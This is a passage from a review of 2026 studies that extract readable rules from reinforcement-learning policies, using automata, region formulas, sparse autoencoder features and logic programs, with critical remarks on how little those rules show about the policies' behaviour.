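Danesh and colleagues had more success with three control tasks whose starting conditions vary. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. After pruning, the automaton had four states and two decision points, and it kept the full score of 500. The policy pushes the cart left at one decision point and right at the other. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity rises above a threshold, so "the pole has started to fall to the right" is a fair name for the event. The switch back depends on both the pole's velocity and its angle, so it is harder to describe in a short phrase.

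In Lunar Lander, pruning barely helped. With the shorter codes, it removed only 11 of 195 decision points, and the score fell from 180 to 172. The policy does use its observations, but Danesh and colleagues could not describe it concisely. They report that distance to the ground was usually the most influential quantity. Full merging shrank one Lunar Lander automaton from 1,389 states to 19, but the score fell from 205 to 147. Merging is supposed to preserve behaviour, so wrongly filled gaps are a likely cause of the drop.

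### Regions described by weighted sums

Several studies from 2026 extract something other than an automaton. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible states of a task into regions and fits a simple formula for the action in each. It runs the policy, clusters the visited states, and queries the policy at random points near the cluster centres. A decision tree then splits these points by weighted sums of the variables, and *ORCAID* merges neighbouring regions if one formula fits both well enough.

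In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Two regions, each with its own formula for acceleration, were enough to match the original policy's performance. With x for position and v for velocity, the formulas are 0.8x + 0.4 and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks, with three trained policies per task and three extractions per policy. Its rules generally performed as well as or better than those of three other methods and were usually smaller.

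A small rule can still lack a short description. For Swimmer, a simulated chain of three links, one model had two regions, and the boundary between them was

0.2m₁ + 0.7m₂ + 0.2u₁ − 0.6u₂ + 0.2r₁ > 0.4

where m₁ and m₂ are the angles of the two joints, u₁ and u₂ are the velocities of the tip along the two axes, and r₁ is the rotation speed of the first joint. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe the region as states where the swimmer is folded and has low upward velocity, possibly during its power stroke. This covers the two variables with the largest weights, m₂ and u₂. But suppose m₂ is 0.7, u₂ is 0.2 and the rest are zero. The sum is 0.37, just outside the region. Changing only m₁ to 0.5 raises it to 0.47, which is inside, although the swimmer's second joint and upward velocity are the same as before.

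They also used the regions to change the policy's behavior. The swimmer is symmetric, so they mirrored a region and forced the policy to apply the original region's formula in the mirrored one. In 61 percent of the Swimmer tests, at least one mirrored rule improved the reward, by up to 4.2 percent. The policy had evidently not learned to handle mirror-image situations equally well, much as the Breakout agents treated the two sides of the wall differently. But the rules cover only the states that the policy visits and those around them, and six language models, not people, rated the rules' clarity.

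### Features for a rejected move

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a policy for which one event is clearly important. The agent must sort nine objects into four buckets. A hidden rule assigns each shape to a bucket, and the environment accepts or rejects every move. The two possible rules disagree about every shape, so a single rejection reveals which one applies. The policy is a transformer that receives up to eight earlier rounds as input, and its weights were frozen during the tests.

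In one episode, the agent put a triangle in bucket 2, and the environment rejected the move. It then put a triangle in bucket 3 and a star in bucket 1, both correct under the other rule. Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's activity as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. One feature was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that succeeds about half the time.

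They then selected features that, when active, correctly indicated a particular shape or bucket at least 80 percent of the time. For buckets, at least one selected feature was active in every relevant decision, compared with 78.5 percent for shapes. But when any of a bucket's features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51 percent of the time. A group of features can be less accurate than its members if they are right in the same cases but wrong in different ones. For example, if four features are all active in the same 80 correct cases, and each is also active in 20 different wrong ones, each feature is right 80 percent of the time, but the group is right in only 80 of 160 cases.

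These features also describe the agent's choices more directly than they describe the rejection that changes those choices. The training objective rewarded the autoencoder for predicting the action, which partly explains its success with buckets. As with a probe, the match doesn't show that the policy uses the features. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about the agent's behaviour is qualitative. A direct test would change "accepted" to "rejected" in the record and measure how often the next move follows the other rule. The experimenter would also have to put the object back on the board, because accepted objects disappear.

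### Rules in a vocabulary chosen beforehand

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, avoid classes that can't be named by having a person define the terms first. In their warehouse task, two robots fetch requested shelves, and one such term is "a requested shelf is to the north at distance 1". A program translates each recorded state into these terms, and another searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the recorded actions. One rule it found is that a robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

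Each rule is readable, but together the rules cover little of the behaviour. Veronese and colleagues measure how often the rules imply the action that the robot took. This rate rose from about 8 percent early in training to almost 30 percent at the end, so most actions remained unexplained. The rules fitted shelf loading much better than moving or turning. The measure is also lenient because it ignores false alarms, so a rule that always implied "forward" would get a perfect rate for that action.

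To find out which terms matter, they scrambled the values in the rules, for example by replacing "carrying a requested shelf" with "carrying another shelf", and recomputed the rate. It dropped most when they scrambled what the robot was carrying and where the requested shelves were, and least when they scrambled the other robot's position. This shows which terms the description depends on. To learn whether the robots themselves react to a requested shelf, an experimenter would have to move the shelf and record where the robots go.
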